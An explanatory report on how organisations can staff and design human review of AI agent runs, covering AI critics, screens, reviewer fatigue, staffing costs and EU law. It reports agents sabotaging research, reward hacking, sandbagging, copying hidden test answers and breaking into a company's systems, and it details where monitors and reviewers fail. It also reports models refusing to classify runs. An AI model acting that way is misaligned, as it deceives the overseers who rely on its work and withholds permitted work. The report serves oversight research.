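Making realistic cases takes some care. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and explain each one as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder to find than the ones people had already caught in ordinary AI-written code, but they differed from the mistakes models make naturally.

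Someone else should check that each planted flaw is really a flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers compared an original experiment design with an altered one and chose the sounder design. They then learned what the flaw was and rated it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. A specialist could do the same for agent runs and discard those with doubtful flaws. The organisation must also make sure that a planted command can't run even if the reviewer approves it.

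Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted case take a break, change tasks or get more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that the score can become a target in itself. For example, reviewers may start flagging everything if only missed cases count against them.

### Corrections, bonuses and workload

Beck and colleagues designed the emissions study to test how working conditions affect reviewers. Each participant checked ten figures and marked each as correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect, so for them rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it.

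These participants rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, which Beck and colleagues interpret as reduced engagement. But the participants also rejected fewer right figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66% for the others), though the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

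This reluctance would still be dangerous where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm. Reviewers who have to repair every run they reject, or write a long report about it, have a reason to approve doubtful ones. Beck and colleagues recommend having a different group make the corrections, although they did not test this.

The AI system's early performance had no measurable effect. Its first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. However, three figures may be too few to change anyone's habits.

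A bonus did not help either. Half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win. But if people miss errors because they don't understand the rules, paying them more will not help.

Reviewers also need a manageable number of cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends 500. In its mathematical model, a tired person approves more dangerous actions, so sending them every doubtful action can be less safe than sending only the most serious ones. The paper did not measure real reviewers, so its model can't supply a daily limit. An organisation could look for its own limit by checking whether people miss more planted cases late in a shift.

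### AI-written critiques

An AI system can help a reviewer by writing critiques, short comments that each point to a possible flaw. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles. Some of OpenAI's hired raters looked for flaws without help, while others also saw eight critiques from a language model and could use or edit them.

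Raters with critiques reported about 50% more flaws. To check that these were real, the researchers had other raters write summaries that were misleading in a specific way. Raters with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The critiques didn't make raters noticeably less selective, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the comments from raters with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% from those without.

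McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, criticising Python code. They trained a model called CriticGPT for this and compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in the language. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The drawback was clearer here, because CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the contractors.

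Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors. Their main contribution was therefore to remove some of CriticGPT's false claims. A lay reviewer who cannot read code would be much less able to do this.

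Newer systems find more errors but still miss some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which were also the hardest planted errors for Park and colleagues' readers. Using several systems would therefore catch more errors, but if they flag nothing, reviewers should not take that as proof that nothing is missing. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably increase with each added system.

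How critiques are presented to reviewers may also matter. In a controlled study, *ExCritique* (2026) found that people identified a larger number of problematic AI-written explanations with an interactive critiquing tool than with a simpler one. The interactive tool is intended for researchers and practitioners, so lay reviewers may benefit less.

### Showing a verdict, a critique or the evidence

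Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of help for crowdworkers checking facts. Their AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers split participants into ten groups and showed each group different parts of this output, or none of it. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

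| Shown to the reviewer | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Lower than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, a verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower than with no help |
| Verdict and confidence only | Higher than with no help | Lower than with no help |
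| Two opposing cases | No reliable change | No reliable change |

People relied too much on the assistant's verdict when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. They followed it when it was right, but also when it was wrong, and so made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, probably because people still had to reach their own conclusion.

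Showing only evidence gave a small advantage, about four percentage points overall, that did not last. In the third wave, the more experienced reviewers did no better with the evidence than without it, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation should therefore retest its reviewers as they gain experience, because help that is useful to beginners may make them less accurate once they have improved.

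No experiment seems to have compared critiques with verdicts and bare evidence. A critique contains some of each, since it asserts that something is wrong and identifies where the reviewer should look. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could mean that the critique anchored the four readers' judgement, in which case their ratings were not independent, but there were too few readers to be sure.

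A cautious design would show the reviewer the suspicious step and the relevant evidence from the trace or finished work, and reveal the critic's conclusion only after the reviewer has recorded their own. This design would still need testing, because other plausible aids, such as the AI-written research questions that Recchia and colleagues tried, did not help overall.

### Losing the skill to review

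People may become less able to check automation as they rely on it more. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "irony of automation", a phrase Bainbridge introduced in 1983. An operator whose system usually works gets little practice, but has to take over in the rare and difficult cases when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. They cite developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research in other fields, including a study in which cockpit automation eroded airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

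This evidence makes the danger plausible, but none of it shows how people's ability to detect an agent's misbehaviour changes over months or years. Flying by hand and writing essays are different skills from reviewing. The crowdworkers in Jain and colleagues' study even improved between waves, although some had used the AI assistant in the meantime. Regular reviewing may therefore preserve the skill if people keep making their own judgements.

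One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often as part of a long plan the person has to keep in mind. They concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures including regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, compulsory breaks, and shifts for long or high-stakes reviews. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These measures are reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them together.

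Lay reviewers depend on specialists to write their rules and handle difficult cases. If agents do all the routine work in a field, junior staff may never learn enough to become specialists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving junior staff tasks just beyond their current ability, with AI help that decreases as they improve.

### What a reviewer needs

Before asking someone to review an agent, an organisation should check that the person has:

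- Access to the results as well as the agent's report. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers judged from text alone whether an AI system had really followed instructions about how to work. Their majority vote recognised none of the 15 responses that had. A reviewer should be able to open the files, web pages or test results that the agent claims to have produced.
- Enough time for the checks that matter. Participants in the emissions study who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors, though they also raised more false alarms. The organisation should time some careful reviews before it sets a quota, and should not reward reviewers for speed alone.
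- A stated standard, with examples. It should say what the agent had permission to do, which faults count as misbehaviour and what to do when the evidence is unclear.
- Feedback on known cases, both during training and at work. Reviewers should learn which faults they missed and which good runs they wrongly flagged.
- Authority to stop the agent or pass the case to a specialist. The reviewer should know whom to contact, and the agent should remain paused until that person answers. Raising a doubt should take no more effort than approving the run, and the reviewer should not lose pay or miss a target by doing so.

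## Deciding how many reviewers to hire and of which kind

An organisation has to decide how many runs people will read, how many people will read each run and how much those people need to know. If an AI system first selects the runs worth reading, a handful of reviewers may catch almost as many bad runs as several dozen who read everything. That saving depends on the AI system's accuracy, which has varied widely in tests.

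### A staffing calculation

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a week and 2% of them are bad, roughly the rate of severe cases in SWE-chat. All the rates here are assumptions. A review takes seven minutes, about as long as people needed with the Magentic-UI summaries. Reviewers catch 66% of the bad runs, matching the hit rate of the average scalex.dev player, and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones. An AI screen, a model that reads every run and passes the suspicious ones to people, catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

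| Arrangement | Bad runs caught (of 200) | Good runs wrongly flagged (of 9,800) | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per run | 132 | 980 | 1,170 hours |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 146 | 274 | 3,500 hours |
| Three reviewers, one flag is enough | 192 | 2,656 | 3,500 hours |
| AI screen, then one reviewer | 125 | 49 | 80 hours |

If each person reviews for 25 hours a week, assigning one reviewer to each run requires 47 people, assigning three requires 140, and using the AI screen requires four.

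If each reviewer flags a run with probability *p*, at least two of three independent reviewers flag it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 73% for a bad run (*p* = 0.66) and 2.8% for a good one (*p* = 0.10). Majority voting removes most of the false alarms but catches only 14 more bad runs than a single reviewer would, and each of those takes more than 160 extra hours of review. An organisation that wants a majority verdict can get the same one in about 2,550 hours, less time than three full reviews take, by calling in the third reviewer only when the other two disagree.

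The screen passes 680 runs to the reviewers, 190 bad and 490 good. Of the 75 bad runs that escape detection, the screen misses 10 and the reviewers miss 65. Under these assumptions, the reviewers would catch only about seven more bad runs if the screen were perfect, so the organisation would do better to improve human review.

Each catch takes much more work when bad runs are rarer. With one reviewer per run, catching a bad run takes about nine hours of review time if 2% of runs are bad, and about 88 hours if 0.2% are. With the screen, the time per catch rises from 38 minutes to nearly five hours. The number of runs waiting for review falls only from 680 to 518, because most of them are good runs that the screen flagged by mistake.

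### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, but some faults are hard for everyone to see. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher played the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with hidden flaws that changed the main conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged records. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience of machine learning examined the records for up to 90 minutes each. They had AI assistance and could rerun the code.

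The auditors could barely tell sabotaged records from honest ones. In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged record and one of an honest record, the auditor was more suspicious of the sabotaged record 59% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. At one threshold, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flagged records would actually be sabotaged.

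Three to six people audited each record, but none of them even partly identified 16 of the 33 planted flaws. Auditors at least partly identified a flaw in 26% of the cases where they had the chance. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find and the auditors had missed them independently, everyone would have missed only about eight. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none of the five noticed the other two.

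The same problem could undermine the staffing calculation. Suppose 60 of the 200 bad runs contain a fault that no lay reviewer can see, such as an unsafe drug dose copied correctly from a prescription. Each reviewer catches 132 of the other 140, so the overall hit rate is still 66%. A majority of three would now catch 139 bad runs instead of 146. If one flag were enough, three reviewers would catch 140 instead of 192. If half of the false alarms also came from 490 harmless runs that look alarming to everyone, a majority would wrongly flag about 565 good runs instead of 274.

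With an AI screen, a shared blind spot can also make the results look better than they are. An organisation might test its screen on runs that lay reviewers have labelled. The reviewers would label the 60 invisible cases as good, so a screen that missed all 60 could still appear to have a hit rate of 95%. The screen and one reviewer would still catch about 125 bad runs, or 63% of the total, but the organisation would think they had caught 90%.

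False alarms after screening would probably also exceed the 49 in the table, because good runs that the screen flags may look suspicious to a person too. If reviewers wrongly flagged 40% of these runs instead of 10%, there would be 196 false alarms.

Adding a different kind of reviewer may help more than adding another of the same kind. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that none of the human auditors noticed. Pooling several human audits also revealed more flaws, though the researchers assumed that someone could tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

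### How accurate AI screens are

The assumed hit rate of 95% is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 AI models on software and research tasks, and people checked 2,690 of them by hand. Some runs contained reward hacking, and others contained sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

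In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the runs, so an organisation should check that a new model will do the job before relying on it.

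These tests probably overstate how well the monitors detect misbehavior. METR had found only 103 unprompted runs with reward hacking. It produced the sandbagging runs mostly by instructing a model to underperform and then removing mentions of the instruction from its reasoning text. METR warns that such examples are often obvious. The monitors needed the reasoning text to detect sandbagging well, whereas cheating on a task was usually visible in the agent's code.

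Even a good screen leaves reviewers with many false alarms to check. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the research, gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A screen with a 98% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs were bad. In the staffing example, where 2% of runs are bad, the screen raises about 5,200 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

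Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where an organisation must catch nearly every case. An estimate can be corrected for false alarms with a standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of runs flagged, then divides the result by the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The screen in the example flags 6.8% of runs, so the estimate is (6.8 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 2%. But if the true false alarm rate were 6%, the correct estimate would be 0.9%. The organisation therefore needs to measure the screen's error rates on its own runs.

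A screen can also miss most or all of the problems that human review finds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored its test conversations, and a separate automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none of them.

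The problems it missed often involved several turns of the conversation. In one scenario, a customer with items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a reviewer has to check the items in the cart against the allergy. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's tone of voice and personalised its replies. None of these criteria covered safety or the contents of the cart.

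The judge had detected many of the defects. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. However, it filed 113 of those 114 under the brand's tone of voice. The judge's scores could not have failed a conversation anyway, because the designers had set the gate to fail one only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

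If the screen in the staffing example caught only 22% of bad runs, as the gate did in its better batch, reviewers would see 44 of them and catch 29. This is only an illustration, because the ordering agent's nine problems were recurring patterns rather than single runs. Still, it shows why an organisation should test the whole route from the model's observation to a human reviewer, for example by planting a faulty run and checking that a reviewer receives it.

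An AI model used to screen transcripts may also be biased toward the agent's view. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which agents from an OpenAI security test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. They reported that GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. A lay reviewer who reads the model's summary may make the same error.

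### Finding unfamiliar faults with Hodoscope

A screen that checks for a list of faults may miss a fault that isn't on the list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that shows people how one group of runs differs from others and lets them decide whether the difference matters. The groups might be different agents doing the same tasks, or one agent doing different tasks.

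Hodoscope splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so that searching for a function's definition is described the same way in any program. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tool uses these to place every action on a map, with similar actions close together. At each point, the tool subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of one group's actions. Areas where that group has unusually many actions appear in red, and a reviewer can click on a point there to read the action.

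The tool exposed a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code that the test's designers removed from a program. A red area for the model MiniMax-M2.5 contained actions that searched the program's history. The designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. After they closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each.

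Zhong and colleagues measured how soon a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach a clear case of misbehaviour. In three collections of runs, the first case came within the first four actions on average. When reviewers chose actions at random, it came after an average of 6, 29 and 91 actions. The suggested order therefore reduced the number of actions needed to find a first example by a factor of six to 23, but this doesn't mean that a team could find every bad run with a sixth of the staff.

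The researchers made the discoveries themselves, and they knew what searching a program's history could reveal. A lay reviewer could probably see the red area but might judge the actions in it to be routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Zhong and colleagues asked it to judge a similar action without describing the task. Hodoscope also relies on differences between groups, so no group will stand out if every agent cheats in the same way on every task. The tool therefore suits a specialist who spends a few hours looking for new faults and then adds descriptions of them to the screen's instructions. When Zhong and colleagues added such descriptions to weaker AI judges' instructions, the judges became somewhat more accurate.

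### A tiered arrangement

An organisation can combine these methods by giving most runs only an automatic check and reserving specialists' time for the cases that need it.

| Tier | What it decides | When a run goes further |
|---|---|---|
| AI screen | Which runs people read, and whether to pause an agent before a dangerous action | The screen finds a possible fault or cannot read part of the record |
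| Trained generalists | Whether the record shows a breach of the written rules | A generalist finds a breach, cannot explain the screen's flag or lacks the knowledge to judge it |
| Specialists | Whether the fault is real, how serious it is and what to change | The fault has caused harm, or similar faults appear in other runs, so managers or a security team must act |
| Random sample, read by specialists | How often the other tiers miss a fault | A specialist finds a fault in a run that the screen or a generalist passed |

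The screen can use signs of trouble outside the agent's record. According to OpenAI, conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A lay user's annoyance can therefore help the screen even if the user can't say what went wrong.

A run should go to a specialist if any generalist flags it, even if the others don't. If two generalists read each of the 680 runs in the example, the specialists would receive 168 bad runs and 93 good ones, compared with 125 bad and 49 good with one generalist. The second reading takes another 80 hours and can catch as many as 43 more bad runs, far more per hour than adding reviewers to all 10,000 runs would.

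A random sample has to include runs that the screen passed, since nobody else will look at them. Specialists should review the sample because lay reviewers would share many of the generalists' blind spots. A 10% false alarm rate would also produce about 30 false alarms in a sample of 300 runs with six bad ones. The specialists should not know the screen's verdict on the runs they review.

A sample of that size can reveal a very poor screen but is too small to confirm an excellent one. If the screen caught only 22% of bad runs, specialists who recognised every fault would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missed case among the 300. If they found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the screen had missed no more than 100 bad runs in the full 10,000. The organisation should keep adding to the sample each week instead of treating one clean result as proof.

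Random checks may also discourage misbehaviour. Using an economic model, Gans and Holden (2026) find in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs people will audit. The organisation should therefore store records where the agent cannot change them and choose which runs to audit after they have finished. Deterrence also requires the developer to penalise misconduct in the agent's training. A company that only uses the agent usually cannot do this, so its checks mainly measure how often the agent misbehaves.

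Suppose a specialist's review takes 30 minutes, and specialists read 75 sampled runs a week to complete 300 every four weeks. With two generalists per flagged run, the organisation would need about seven generalists and seven specialists. That is about 14 people, compared with four in the simplest version with an AI screen and 47 to read every run once.

### How AI developers staff the work

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own agents, with more automated stages before a person becomes involved. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists four automated layers, in order: activation probes, which are small programs that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity; a model that reviews the agent's work; an investigative agent; and an automated investigation. People respond at the end. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated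 attacks, audits of current traffic and attempts to get past it.

Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system analysed tens of millions of coding runs in five months. About 1,000 raised a moderate alert that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none raised the most serious alert. At most about one run in 10,000 needed human review, compared with 680 in the staffing example. The reviewers were not lay people. According to LLMBase, they came from OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams.

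According to LLMBase, the system flagged every interaction that OpenAI's employees had reported through formal channels, as well as some they had not reported. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. We also can't tell from the low number of alerts how many bad runs the system missed.

Anthropic still needed a person when it tested its pre-release audit on models that included three saboteurs. Its automated auditor identified only one of them without help. A human auditor found the evidence for catching the other two by choosing and reading some of the transcripts the system had scored as most concerning, much as a specialist would in the tiered arrangement.

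### Generalists, specialists and pay

AI developers have also been hiring more specialists to write and check training data. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 people from the team that labels and rates its training data. The company said it would employ fewer generalists and ten times as many specialists. Recruiters such as Mercor have built large businesses by supplying doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this work.

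Mercor, which was recruiting at the time, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That figure covers training work in general, not the review of agents. The UK freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, most of whom were not specialists, earned at most about $50 an hour.

If a generalist costs $25 an hour and a specialist $85, having generalists read every run once would cost about $29,000 a week. Sending all 680 flagged runs directly to specialists would cost about the same, and the specialists would see 190 bad runs. If two generalists read the flagged runs first, the cost would fall to about $15,000 and the specialists would see 168 bad runs. Skipping the generalists therefore costs about $630 for each of the 22 extra bad runs the specialists see. That is cheap if a missed fault could expose patients' records, but expensive if it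 would only leave a spelling mistake on a web page. These figures exclude the random sample and the cost of running the screen.

Generalists are worth hiring only while they are much cheaper than specialists. If specialists could review a flagged run in ten minutes instead of 30, having them review all 680 would cost about $9,600. Two generalists and a specialist would cost about $7,700 and still miss the 22 bad runs. An organisation should therefore measure how long its specialists take to review a run before it builds a large team of generalists to save them time.

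### Legal duties in the European Union

For some uses of AI, the law limits who can oversee the system. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding whether someone qualifies for credit. Most coding agents would not count as high-risk.

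Article 14 requires the system's design to allow these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output or stop the system. A lay reviewer could meet these requirements with suitable training, since the Act doesn't demand a professional qualification. But an employer would struggle to defend appointing a reviewer who cannot understand the output or lacks permission to reject it.

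The Act specifies a number of reviewers for only one use, which is identifying people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This resembles requiring both reviewers to agree, which reduces false alarms but misses more true matches.

Under the original Act, these duties start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. The consolidated text of the Act gives the dates in force.

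### Whether to keep lay reviewers

The case for replacing lay reviewers with AI models has become stronger as the models have improved. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the best models probably identified more of the planted flaws than the human auditors, even though the models could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% for identifying flaws, with half credit for a partial answer, while the auditors, who knew more about AI research than a lay reviewer would, averaged 22%. OpenAI also reports that when its AI judges reviewed conversations, they found some problems that the users seemed unable to notice.

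Still, 37% is a poor score, and an organisation that relied on one model would miss whatever that model missed. The comparison is also uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. In the ordering agent's tests, human reviewers found defects that the automatic gate had let through, and Anthropic's auditor needed a person's help to find two of the three saboteurs. The people in both cases knew the system or the subject, so these results support keeping human reviewers more than they support keeping lay ones.

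Lay reviewers are more useful for their numbers than for their lower hourly cost, because an hour spent reading an unremarkable run is usually wasted even when it is cheap. An organisation can hire crowdworkers quickly when an agent suddenly has more work, and a large group can include people with different languages, backgrounds and experience of the service. That variety may make reviewers less likely to all miss the same problems, although nobody seems to have measured how much it helps in reviewing agents.

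The case for hiring lay reviewers is strongest when the question is what users or the public want. A programmer can establish that an agent shared a customer's address with a delivery company, but their training doesn't especially help them judge whether customers would find that acceptable. It also doesn't especially help them judge whether a chatbot pressured someone or whether a summary treated two political parties fairly. For such questions, the organisation should recruit people who resemble those affected, ask each of them separately, and record disagreement instead of treating the minority as mistaken.

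An organisation that already employs lay reviewers can test whether they add anything to its AI screen by giving both the same planted faults and counting those that only the lay reviewers catch. If there are almost none, it can move the reviewers from reading routine runs to judging what users would accept, and spend the money it saves on specialists.
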